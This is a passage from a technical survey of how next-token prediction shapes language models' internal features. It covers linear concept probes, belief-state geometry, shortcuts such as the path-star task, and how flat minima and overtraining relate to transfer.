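The left side doesn't depend on c, so one can average the right side over c with any weights. They use p(c | y), the probability of each concept value given the word alone. Subtracting the same equation for a reference word y₀ removes the softmax denominator:

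(φ_y − φ_y₀)·f(x) = Σ_c [p(c | y) − p(c | y₀)] ln p(c | x) + constant − remainder

The constant comes from the terms ln p(y | c) and is the same for every context, while the remainder comes from ln p(c | x, y) and can vary. Under the diversity condition, which also underlies the linear identifiability of features, enough words have independent differences φ_y − φ_y₀ to solve for f. The features are then a fixed matrix A times the list of log-posteriors, plus a constant vector, minus a transformed remainder.

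The remainder is zero when each of the words used occurs with only one value of c. This is nearly true when c is the language, because "the" indicates English and "le" indicates French. If we treat the language as certain after either word, ln p(c | x, y) is ln 1, or zero. The difference between the two words' logits then equals the log-odds of French against English, up to a constant.

In the restaurant reviews, "delicious" and "bland" both occur under both verdicts. Without the remainder, the formula predicts that the logit of "delicious" minus the logit of "bland" is half the log-odds of a good verdict. The table compares this prediction with the exact difference for several values of the posterior q.

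| q | Half the log-odds | Exact logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 1.07 |
| 0.999 | 3.45 | 1.10 |

The approximation is good while the verdict is uncertain but fails when the verdict is nearly certain. "Delicious" is never more than three times as probable as "bland", so the exact difference between their log probabilities cannot exceed ln 3, while the log-odds of the verdict can grow without limit. A probe can still identify the more likely verdict from the sign of the difference, but it can hardly distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

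To make the remainder small in general, Liu and colleagues assume that the context and the next word together almost determine c. They add two conditions on the words used in the proof. Replacing one word with another must barely change p(c | y), and ln p(c | x, y) must differ from ln p(c | x, y₀) by at most a small δ. As written, the second condition covers all values of c, which is too strong to be useful. By Bayes' rule, the difference it limits equals

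ln[p(y | c)/p(y₀ | c)] − ln[p*(y | x)/p*(y₀ | x)]

Only the second term depends on the context. If the whole expression is always close to zero, the ratio of the two words' probabilities must be nearly the same after every text, so the corresponding component of f barely varies. The theorem's error bound is then at least as large as the variation the theorem is supposed to explain. Words that each indicate a single concept value give a better reason to expect log-linear features than this limit does.

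A probe can recover different things under the two kinds of linearity. Suppose c combines a verdict with a language, so it has four values. The probability of a good verdict is P(good, English) + P(good, French). If the posterior is linear in p*, so is this sum, and a probe on p* can compute it. A probe on log-linear features can only take weighted sums of the four logarithms. If verdict and language are independent given the text, ln P(good, English) − ln P(bad, English) equals the log-odds of the verdict. Otherwise there may be no weights that give the log-odds, because the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their result on probes by comparing texts that differ in one concept and leave little doubt about any concept.

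In general, f also cannot contain the whole list of log-posteriors. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, each with its own log-posterior, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 7,168 features. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* describes the transformation as invertible, but a newer version of the paper drops the word "invertible".

### Testing concept directions

Liu and colleagues first simulated binary concepts linked by random causal graphs, converted them into binary observations, and trained networks to predict hidden parts of those observations. In both sparser and denser graphs, linear probes recovered the concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables for the same number of concepts. This result agrees with the theorem, but more observations would make the concepts easier to infer under almost any theory.

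For real models, they used 27 pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They computed the difference between the features in each pair, trained a linear classifier for each concept, and measured the cosine similarity between every difference and every classifier's weights. The theory predicts values near 1 when the difference and the classifier belong to the same concept, and lower values otherwise. Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 models roughly matched this prediction.

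However, the classifiers were trained on the same pairs that supplied the differences, so classifiers and differences would tend to align even if the features were unrelated to posteriors. Low values for different concepts are also expected, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the concepts have separate linear directions, but it doesn't test whether positions along those directions follow log-posteriors. That test would require texts with known posteriors of intermediate size.

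The team also examined sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each feature vector as a sum of a few learned components, ideally one per concept. For each of the 27 concepts, they found the component that correlated best with the classifier's output. The average correlation was below 0.8 in all four kinds of autoencoder trained on Pythia's features, so even the best components captured the concepts only partly.

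### Whether text has one true distribution

All these results compare a model with p*. If the training corpus alone defines p*, it is of little use for long contexts, because when a context occurs only once, p* gives probability 1 to the word that followed it. A more useful p* describes the process that produced the corpus, so it also covers texts that could have been written but weren't. We can estimate this p* from the corpus only if the process is stable in some way.

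One form of stability is stationarity, which means that the probabilities don't change over time. Real text isn't stationary. For example, the name that follows "The world champion is" depends on the year. A model trained on twenty years of text learns an average over those years, weighted by how much text each contributed. This does no harm if the context reveals the year, because the year acts as one more hidden source. Otherwise, p* is still the best prediction for a random text from the archive, but it may not match the probabilities in any single year.

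Another form is ergodicity, which means that word frequencies in one sufficiently long text approach the probabilities in the whole population. Documents with a hidden source lack this property. If words are independent given the verdict, the frequency of "delicious" in an endless restaurant review approaches 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the verdict, rather than the overall probability of 0.2. Accounts with document-level sources therefore rely on many independent documents. Real documents contain text quoted or copied from one another, so a corpus has fewer independent documents than its size suggests.

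Even a stable p* may not determine which sources produced it. In the earlier example, one-word reviews have the same distribution whether half are good and half are bad or all are mixed. Two-word reviews distinguish these cases, because "delicious" occurs twice in a row with probability 0.05 in the first and 0.04 in the second. Without such evidence, p* is still well defined, but the mixture of sources is not identifiable.

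Corielli (2026), in *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, examines the gap that remains even when a model has learned p* perfectly. People choose words based on facts, intentions and circumstances that they often don't write down. Corielli distinguishes the full process, which depends on both the text and these circumstances, from the text-only distribution p*, which averages over the circumstances, and from the distribution a model has learned. The visible text is sufficient when knowing the circumstances would not improve the prediction of the next word.

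In the restaurant reviews, the verdict is such a circumstance. Knowing it would lower the loss on the next word by an average of 0.052 nats at q = 0.5 and 0.019 nats at q = 0.9. The reduction is zero when the text already makes the verdict certain. Sufficiency therefore varies from one context to another.

Corielli's example is a string that either alternates strictly or comes from a fair coin. Suppose the two are equally likely and the source never changes. After six symbols that alternate perfectly, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of alternation, and p* gives the alternating symbol a probability of 0.985. If the string came from the coin, the true probability is 0.5, so the prediction has an entropy of 0.11 bits while the real uncertainty is 1 bit. Corielli calls the difference a sufficiency gap and the model's misplaced confidence "false authority". The prediction is still calibrated across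 all such strings, because only one in 33 comes from the coin and the alternating symbol comes next in 98.5% of them.

Outside information can reduce the gap. Suppose a retrieved document or a tool indicates that the source is the coin. Corielli shows that this reverses the odds only if the signal's accuracy exceeds the probability that the text alone gives to the other source, here about 97%. A signal that is right 90% of the time lowers the odds against the coin from 32:1 to about 3.6:1. The model must also have learned to treat such signals as evidence, much as the prompts of Xie and colleagues work only for concepts in the training mixture.

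The same limit applies to probes, because features contain no more information than the text. At q = 0.9, a probe for the reviewer's actual verdict is wrong in one review out of ten, however good the language model is.

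## Features about the more distant future

Suppose one restaurant review opens with "I have mixed feelings about this place" and another with "I have strong feelings about this place". The first verdict is certainly mixed, while the second is equally likely to be good or bad. As we saw earlier, if words are independent given the verdict, both reviews have the same next-word probabilities, including 0.2 for "delicious". But the probability that the next two words are "delicious delicious" is 0.04 in the first review and 0.05 in the second.

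The next-word probabilities are therefore a sufficient summary of either text for the next word but not for the next two. Hong defines sufficiency for the next token this way and notes that sufficiency for several tokens is a stronger requirement. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) states the strongest version, in which every function of the future tokens must have the same expected value given the summary as given the full text. The belief state, the posterior over the current hidden state, always meets this requirement. Any summary that meets it also determines the belief state, provided that no hidden states are redundant. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) includes the same condition. Hidden states would be redundant if, for example, we split "good" into two verdicts with identical word probabilities, because we could not tell them apart from any amount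 of text.

The architecture of a perfect next-word predictor determines whether it must represent the two openings differently. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries forward only a state vector. If two texts led to the same state, reading the same continuation after each would produce the same later states and the same predictions at every step. The network would therefore give any particular continuation the same probability after both texts. So if a recurrent network predicts perfectly at every position, its states must be sufficient for predicting the whole future text.

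A transformer doesn't need this, because attention gives it access to what its earlier layers computed for all the earlier words. When "delicious" appears, it can use the opening sentence again to give a second "delicious" a probability of 0.2 or 0.25, depending on the opening. The features f come after the last attention layer, so later positions cannot use them. A transformer could therefore predict every word perfectly and still have identical features f for the two openings. Even a model that had lost the difference, and so predicted 0.225 in both cases, would have a loss only about 0.003 nats higher on that word.

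### Belief states in transformer activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such information in small transformers trained on sequences generated by hidden Markov models. They could calculate the exact belief state after any sequence by updating it with each token. The update multiplies the current belief by a matrix that gives the probability of producing that token and moving to each state, then rescales the result to sum to 1. They fitted a linear regression to predict these beliefs from the residual stream, the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

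Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression recovered the fractal from the 64 numbers in the final layer. It also worked on the 80% of inputs left out of the fit. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point. However, different beliefs in Mess3 lead to different next-token predictions, so even a one-step predictor has to distinguish them.

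The second process avoids this problem. It repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the first is still needed to predict the third. A predictor that starts in the middle of a cycle also has to work out its position, which gives 36 belief states in all. The regression failed on every individual layer, including the final one, but succeeded on the activations of all layers joined into one long vector.

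The distances between the recovered beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. These figures are not fully independent evidence, because Shai and colleagues had fitted the regression to the true beliefs. The contrast between layers is more informative. The network had computed distinctions that it did not need for the next token, but a linear probe on its final layer would have missed them. Good prediction does not require representing the beliefs linearly, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without doing so. The linear form must therefore come from training.

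A belief about real text would often be too large to store whole, since even twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes that ran at the same time and jointly determined each token. A joint belief about all five processes would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would take only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and results were similar in larger networks that had room for all 242.

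Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information if the processes are independent given the tokens. When the processes weren't independent in this way, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later. In these experiments, though, the belief about each process corresponded exactly to a prediction of that process's next output. The experiments therefore show how transformers arrange beliefs, but not whether transformers keep information about the more distant future.

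Later work studies large models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) examines beliefs that form while a model reads a hidden Markov model's output in its prompt. In ordinary text nobody knows the correct belief, so *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for groups of components that look like a belief. Such a group can have the right shape by accident if each component covers a different range of the same variable. The paper therefore requires the whole group to predict the model's next-token behaviour better than its best single component does. Only one group had support from both this kind of test and interventions on the model. That group may still contain only next-token information, since the test uses next-token behaviour.

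### Where the training signal comes from

Rofin and colleagues explain how next-token training can produce features about the more distant future. They take the activation at one position and layer and split the gradient of the loss into three parts. The direct part passes through the activation to the prediction at the same position. The pre-cached part passes through the activation and then, by attention, to predictions at later positions. The shared part bypasses the activation but can still affect which features it contains, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If training changes those weights to compute a feature at positions where it helps, they will compute it at other positions too.

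In the restaurant reviews, the direct part gives no reason to distinguish "mixed feelings" from "strong feelings", but the pre-cached part does, because the distinction helps predict the word after "delicious". The shared part may also help, since the weights that process these openings also process "I love this place", where the verdict affects the next word. The pre-cached part is always zero for the features f, because no later position reads them.

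Two artificial tasks test the explanation. In Majority, a sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, and each of the next ten tokens is the most frequent one so far (or one of them, if there is a tie). In Conditioned Majority, the last ten tokens depend on which token most often followed "A" in the first ten. To solve it, a transformer has to record at each position whether the preceding token was "A", and a second attention layer has to use this information later. Neither the running majority nor the record about "A" helps predict the next token while the tokens are still random.

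Rofin and colleagues then removed two parts of the signal, pre-caching and sharing. They removed pre-caching by blocking the gradients that flow from later predictions to activations at earlier positions, which they call myopic training. They removed sharing by giving the network separate parameters for the two halves of the sequence. Linear probes on the first layer recovered both features least reliably when both parts were missing, and restoring either part made recovery more reliable. Without pre-caching, the models could not learn Conditioned Majority at all, with or without sharing.

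### Boards with the same legal moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flipping each other's. OthelloGPT is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves. If the training games consist of random legal moves, these boards, like the two restaurant reviews, have the same true probabilities for what comes next but can lead to different continuations.

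*From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that a linear probe on OthelloGPT's activations identifies whether a square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's with 99.4% accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the activations along such probes' directions also changed the model's moves, so the model evidently represents the board and uses that representation.

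In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a different test and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They gave each board a random label, fine-tuned their own Othello models on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that generalises from the board should usually treat different boards differently. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a pre-trained transformer scored 0.625 on pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves. It tended to merge boards with the same legal moves, which next-move prediction does not distinguish.

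They found the same tendency with a walker on a line of five positions, where the three inner positions all allow the same moves. The transformer did worse than the recurrent and state-space models. For example, an LSTM scored 0.78 for treating the same position consistently and 0.92 for distinguishing different ones, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. This fits the argument that recurrent networks have to carry the information forward, although the architectures also differ in other ways.

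A model can score low on this test and still benefit from transfer. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.62 at telling Othello boards apart, while an identical network without pre-training scored 0.84. But pre-training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% at deciding which player has more discs, a task that depends on the board.

Rofin and colleagues can explain why the model represents the whole board but favours some squares. They call an occupied square useful if flipping its disc would change the legal moves, and useless otherwise. They trained an Othello transformer twice along exactly the same path and, during the second run, measured how far each part of the gradient moved the probes' readings towards their final values. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals.

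| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part contributes to useful squares but has no detectable effect on useless ones. The model still learns the useless squares, mostly through the shared part and slightly through pre-caching. The intervals cover only 16 central squares in a single training run, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs.

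### Continuations that pass every small test

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a general guarantee about a model's output over the more distant future. It considers tests that take a passage and the k tokens after it as input and output yes or no. For example, a test might check whether a calculation is correct. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's continuations and for real ones, averaged over positions in real documents.

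Any test with an advantage α can be used to improve the model. If the test accepts the model's continuations too often, the correction multiplies the probability of each accepted continuation by e^(−α) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Applying this correction to a suitable set of non-overlapping windows lowers the average next-token loss by at least α²/(4k). A slightly larger recurrent network can contain both the old model and the test, so it can compute the corrected probabilities.

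One can therefore train a recurrent network to the lowest loss possible for its size, then do the same with a slightly larger one. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k), no test up to the chosen size and running time has an advantage above ε against the first network. The loss can fall by that much only a limited number of times, so with a randomly chosen starting size, two networks are enough with probability at least 0.9. This procedure doesn't require knowing the tests in advance. The required network size grows only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the tests, and does not depend on the length of the documents.

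The guarantee's conditions are hard to meet in practice. A model that did not retain which feelings the reviewer had announced would give "delicious delicious" a probability of 0.045 in both reviews, an error of 0.005. To rule out an average advantage of that size for k = 2, the loss must be within about 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats of what the next network achieves. The bound on the network's running time then contains 8 raised to a power proportional to 80,000. Some rapid growth with k is probably unavoidable, because a small test can check a claimed factorisation by multiplying two numbers, but the model has to find the factors to pass it.

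The theorem does not establish that a model has useful features, because the tests depend only on text. Two models with the same next-token probabilities produce the same distribution of continuations, so they get the same result on every test, however much their features differ. A recurrent network needs different states for passages with different continuations, but a linear probe may not be able to detect the difference. For instance, the network could store the words of the opening sentence and work out what they imply only when it makes each prediction.

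The orbit experiments of Vafa and colleagues show that a model's outputs can be accurate even when its features are poorly suited to a related task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions 100 steps ahead with a mean squared error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.04 for assuming that each planet stays where it is. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, using the correct forces at 1% of the points, but its predictions for the other points were poor.

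In a larger test, they searched for formulas that described the model's predicted forces. They got a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. They found the correct law every time when they instead used predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. This method averaged the forces of the two most similar states.

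A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so its positions reveal little about a force proportional to that mass. This doesn't explain the poor results on our solar system, because the researchers had removed the mass by scaling the forces so that the largest for each planet was 1. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal both masses, and the results were just as poor.

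Even so, the model may have had a sufficient summary of the future. The shape and orientation of an ellipse, the planet's place on it and the time per orbit predict all later positions as well as Newton's quantities do. Any invertible recoding of a sufficient summary is also sufficient. The current positions in the input are even enough to calculate the distance to the sun, which determines the scaled force. But the model lacked a form of the information from which fine-tuning could learn the force with few labels.

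### When later tokens give no help

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task in which training does not even lead to good next-token predictions. The prompt lists, in random order, the connections of a star-shaped graph with several arms, then names the centre and the end of one arm. The model must write out the path from the centre to that end. Only the first step is hard, because it requires choosing the right arm. The simplest way to choose it is to trace the path backwards from the end.

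During training, the model always sees the correct earlier part of the path, so it can predict each later step by looking up a single connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once a model has learned this shortcut, predicting the later steps no longer trains it to work out the path in advance. In Rofin and colleagues' terms, these predictions provide no pre-cached signal for planning.

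The table shows how often GPT-2 Large produced the correct path on new graphs, after training on 200,000 graphs of the same shape. Each path has five nodes, including the centre. For the last column, the researchers replaced the correct earlier steps with uninformative tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt.

| Arms | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Earlier steps hidden |
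|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

After ordinary training, the models picked the right arm no more often than chance. Hiding the earlier steps helped GPT-2 Large on many graphs, but it rarely helped smaller models trained from scratch. The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone, and it still chose the right one of five arms only 18.9% of the time. This rules out the possibility that the model could have learned the first step if the shortcut hadn't interfered.

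This failure does not contradict the theorems about accurate predictors, because the model's excess loss is large. With five arms, a model that cannot identify the right one has a loss of at least ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats on the first step. A small test could detect the failure about 80% of the time by checking whether the path ends in the right place. Cao and Vempala assume that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, but gradient descent evidently did not do so here.

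Later studies refined this explanation. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) solved a two-arm version with 100% accuracy by training on a masked objective that doesn't depend on left-to-right order, while models trained on two other objectives stayed near 50%. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also found evidence against showing models the correct earlier steps, but its alternative worked inconsistently. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), next-token transformers can represent a solution, but it was still unclear whether ordinary training could find it.

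A shortcut can also let a model predict just as well without using a latent variable. In a task from *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), each sequence names two siblings and then their parent. The natural way to generate a sequence is to choose the parent first, but a next-token predictor can instead learn which siblings follow each other and look up the parent once it has both names. If each parent has 50 children, the shortcut requires learning 2,450 ordered sibling pairs per parent instead of 50 parent-child links. With enough data, both methods give the same p*, but the shortcut doesn't use the parent to predict the second sibling.

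### What decides the outcome

The majority task also has a shortcut, since repeating the eleventh token is a good guess for the tokens after it. Transformers still learn to count, because training on the eleventh token alone is enough. A rough count improves the prediction a little, so gradient descent can improve the count gradually. On the star-shaped graphs, however, a network that correctly traces two of the three steps back from the end still predicts no better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, without help from later tokens, training then has to search through a set of possible procedures that grows exponentially with the length of the path.

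A distinction that matters only later in the text tends to survive training if a partial version of it already helps, and if it either reduces a later error that no shortcut removes or is already computed by the network for other positions. Training on a worked solution can supply the missing steps. If the text lists the path backwards before the answer, each step is again a simple lookup.

In ordinary text, training on later predictions influences the features a model learns at earlier positions. When Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, blocking the gradients from later predictions raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well with and without those gradients, so the models learned simple syntax mainly because it helps predict the next word.

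The team also removed components of the activations in Google's Gemma 2 and compared how this affected the next prediction and later ones. The components that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to a linear forecast of later tokens than those that mainly affected the next prediction. Much of what a model's activations reveal about later words may therefore be a by-product of predicting the next one, because neighbouring words depend on similar things.

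This favours the tasks that probes usually test. The topic of an article or the verdict of a review affects the next word as well as later ones, so the direct signal alone can put it into f. Information that matters only later is less reliably kept in the last layers, which mainly serve the next prediction. In the Othello model of Rofin and colleagues, the gap between useful and useless squares widened with depth. But the loss can be small. *From States to Dynamics* examined an OthelloGPT in which a probe on the last layer still classified 99.4% of squares correctly.

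## Equal pre-training loss, unequal transfer

The counterexamples proved that models with nearly equal predictions can have features of very different quality, but theorists built those models by hand. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that models produced by actual training can also predict equally well but transfer unequally, at least on text simple enough for p* to be computable.

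### Three corpora with known probabilities

The first corpus came from a random context-free grammar with 200 words, 50 hidden symbols and sentences of up to 32 words. Tasks A, B and C were to identify the most probable hidden symbol above a span of 32, 16 and 8 words, respectively. The second corpus came from a hidden Markov model with 200 words and 100 states, and the task was to identify the state at a given position. The smallest OPT model generated the third corpus, which had 200 million short texts using only the model's 2,000 most frequent tokens. Its tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews and QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question.

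The team trained transformers (LSTMs for the hidden Markov model) to predict one masked word per sentence. Because they knew the process that generated each corpus, they could calculate the lowest achievable loss, which is 3.196 nats for the grammar, 3.758 for the hidden Markov model and 1.865 for the OPT text. They then compared models whose loss was close to the minimum for their corpus.

Among models with almost the same pre-training loss, the larger ones raised the accuracy of linear probes by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the OPT text. A wider model also gives the probe more inputs, but randomly projecting the features down to 512 numbers did not change the results. Accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss had levelled off, by 1.6 points in a run on the grammar and 4.0 in a run on the hidden Markov model.

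The team also trained a transformer to have bad features. During pre-training, they repeatedly fitted a linear classifier to labelled examples of the task, then adjusted the transformer so that this classifier did worse on other examples, while still minimising the ordinary loss. Finally, they ran a probe on a "look-up table", which lists the exact probabilities p* for every position in the sentence. The results table compares both with a normally trained transformer of the same size as the adversarial one (235 million parameters).

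| Input to the probe | Pre-training loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained transformer | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarially trained transformer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of p* | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

### The look-up table and natural tasks

The last row is hard to explain with the natural-task account, which attributes transfer to predictions close to p*. A probe given p* itself did badly. The transformer predicted slightly worse but transferred much better, so something other than closeness to p* must explain its success.

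A defender can reply that the theorem covers only natural tasks, and that these tasks are evidently not natural with a small τ. That is unsurprising for symbols high in a grammar's tree. This reply is consistent with the theorem but leaves the 89.9% unexplained.

A better reply is that the probe received the probabilities in an unhelpful form. Softmax features are linear in the logarithms of probabilities, which probably helped f beat Φp in GPT-2. Liu and colleagues describe the look-up table as a model whose output matrix is the identity, but a softmax head with that matrix would need ln p* as its features. A probe on the logarithms would have been a fairer comparison. The table's entry for a position also omits the word at that position, while a transformer reading the unmasked sentence can keep that word in its features.

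Neither point explains the result for the adversarial model, which has the same architecture and nearly the same loss as the normal one but scores almost seven points lower on both tasks. The identifiability theorem allows this gap. The grammar's 200 words can fix at most 199 directions of f, while the transformers had up to 1,536 features, so in the wide models most of f could change without affecting the predictions. The normal model's excess loss is also only 0.008 nats, but that is enough to make the natural-task bound uninformative for any B above 8.

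The adversarial training used the task's labels, so it proves only that a model can reach this pre-training loss with features that transfer poorly. Ordinary training reached the same loss without the labels and produced better features. It must therefore have an implicit bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with equal loss.

### Gradient noise and flat minima

Liu and colleagues suggest that the bias is towards flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The trace adds up the curvature along all the parameters, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

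The argument begins with the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few random examples at each step. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, but the gradient for a single example usually isn't, because even a perfect model can't know which word will occur. The noise therefore never stops. Its size is also tied to the curvature. When the model's probabilities equal p*, differentiating the identity Σp = 1 twice gives

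covariance of the gradients = Hessian of the loss

A model with two parameters, x and y, shows how training can favour lower curvature among equally good minima. Its loss is the minimum value plus ½h(y)x², so every point with x = 0 is a minimum with curvature h(y). With learning rate η, each step pulls x back towards 0 by ηh(y)x and adds noise of variance η²h(y). These effects balance when the variance of x is about η/2. The slope of the loss in y is ½h′(y)x², which then averages about ηh′(y)/4. Each step therefore moves y by about −η²h′(y)/4 on average, towards lower curvature, even though all the minima have the same loss.

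Liu and colleagues prove this for general models, with the trace of the Hessian in place of h and the same factor of ¼. The theorem assumes that the minima form a smooth connected surface and that training starts on it, and it holds in the limit as the learning rate goes to zero. Averaging over batches of size b slows the drift by a factor of b. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 4,096, the drift per step is only 6 × 10⁻¹¹ times the slope of the trace. The theorem applies to plain SGD, but the team trained the models in the table with AdamW. AdamW is the usual optimiser for language models, and it rescales each parameter's steps.

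In the experiments, flatter models transferred better. On task C, the normally trained transformer had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the adversarial one. In the longer training runs, which used SGD, the trace fell as accuracy rose. To compare models of different sizes, the team treated each small transformer as a large one with duplicated weights. Across sizes with almost equal loss on the grammar, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

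These are correlations, and flatness can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying f by 10 and dividing Φ by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the curvature with respect to Φ by a factor of 100. A sharp model can therefore have the same information in its features as a flat one. If flatness correlates with transfer, it does so among the models that training tends to reach, and the drift theorem doesn't explain why.

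### A case where the flattest solution transfers

Liu and colleagues prove the missing step for one artificial language. Each sentence consists of equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order, and the model must predict a masked bracket. For example, (()?)) has two opening and three closing brackets visible, so the hidden one must be an opening bracket. The downstream task is to compute the difference between the two counts in arbitrary strings of brackets, where the difference can be much larger than one.

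A one-layer transformer can solve the masked task with two neurons, one measuring any surplus of opening brackets and the other any surplus of closing brackets. It can also use many random neurons whose positive and negative contributions add up to the right answer. Both solutions have zero loss, but the second is sharper because its neurons' outputs partly cancel, while each neuron still adds to the curvature. Only one of the two counting neurons is active at a time, so their outputs never cancel.

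Suppose we keep the features of the solution with the smallest trace and refit the output layer on n labelled strings, choosing the smallest weights that fit. The theorem shows that the refitted model computes the difference correctly for all strings with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. With ten labelled strings, that probability is at least 99.9%.

This theorem shows that flatness leads to transfer in the bracket language, but it doesn't combine with the theorem about SGD, which shows that noise leads to flatness when words are unpredictable. In the bracket language the hidden symbol is certain, so at zero loss the gradient of every example is zero and the noise disappears. SGD would then stay at whichever solution it reached first, flat or sharp.

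Architecture can also favour some features over others that give the same predictions. Wang analyses encoders that apply one block of layers repeatedly. Such an encoder can approximate features well only if each token's features are a smooth function of its neighbours' features and errors shrink with every pass. For example, if errors halve each time, ten passes reduce the initial error about a thousandfold, though the total error can't fall below a limit set by how well the block fits. This favours features that can be rebuilt stably from their context. But this result concerns what the architecture can express, and gradient descent might still find other features.

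### Longer pre-training can make fine-tuning worse

Large models trained on real text are far from any known minimum of the loss, and training them longer can reduce how much ability they keep when their weights are later changed. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pre-training, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on a set of school science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did roughly as well as one pre-trained on 1.5 trillion.

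The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,500 when OLMo-1B began to show the effect, so the result doesn't rule out the same problem with more training. The checkpoints also came from a single run with a falling learning rate, which is a confounder.

Springer and colleagues trained small models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. They found that adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights and fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate both did more damage the longer a model had trained. When they tuned the learning rate for each model of 30 million parameters, very long pre-training eventually hurt performance on the fine-tuning task for only two of six datasets. It eventually hurt the fine-tuned model's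 predictions on the original web text for four of the six, so the main harm was forgetting.

They explain this with a two-layer linear network, which learns the singular values of its target matrix one at a time, largest first. Suppose the network is d units wide and noise of variance γ² hits every weight. Learning a singular value σ reduces the squared error by σ², but it also gives the noise more to act on, which adds 2dγ²σ. The change in the error after the noise is therefore

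(2dγ² − σ)σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a singular value σ helps as long as σ is above 0.5. Learning a singular value of 0.1 lowers the base model's loss by 0.01, but the noise then adds 0.05 to the loss. Past a certain point, training the network longer therefore improves the base model but makes it worse once noise is added.

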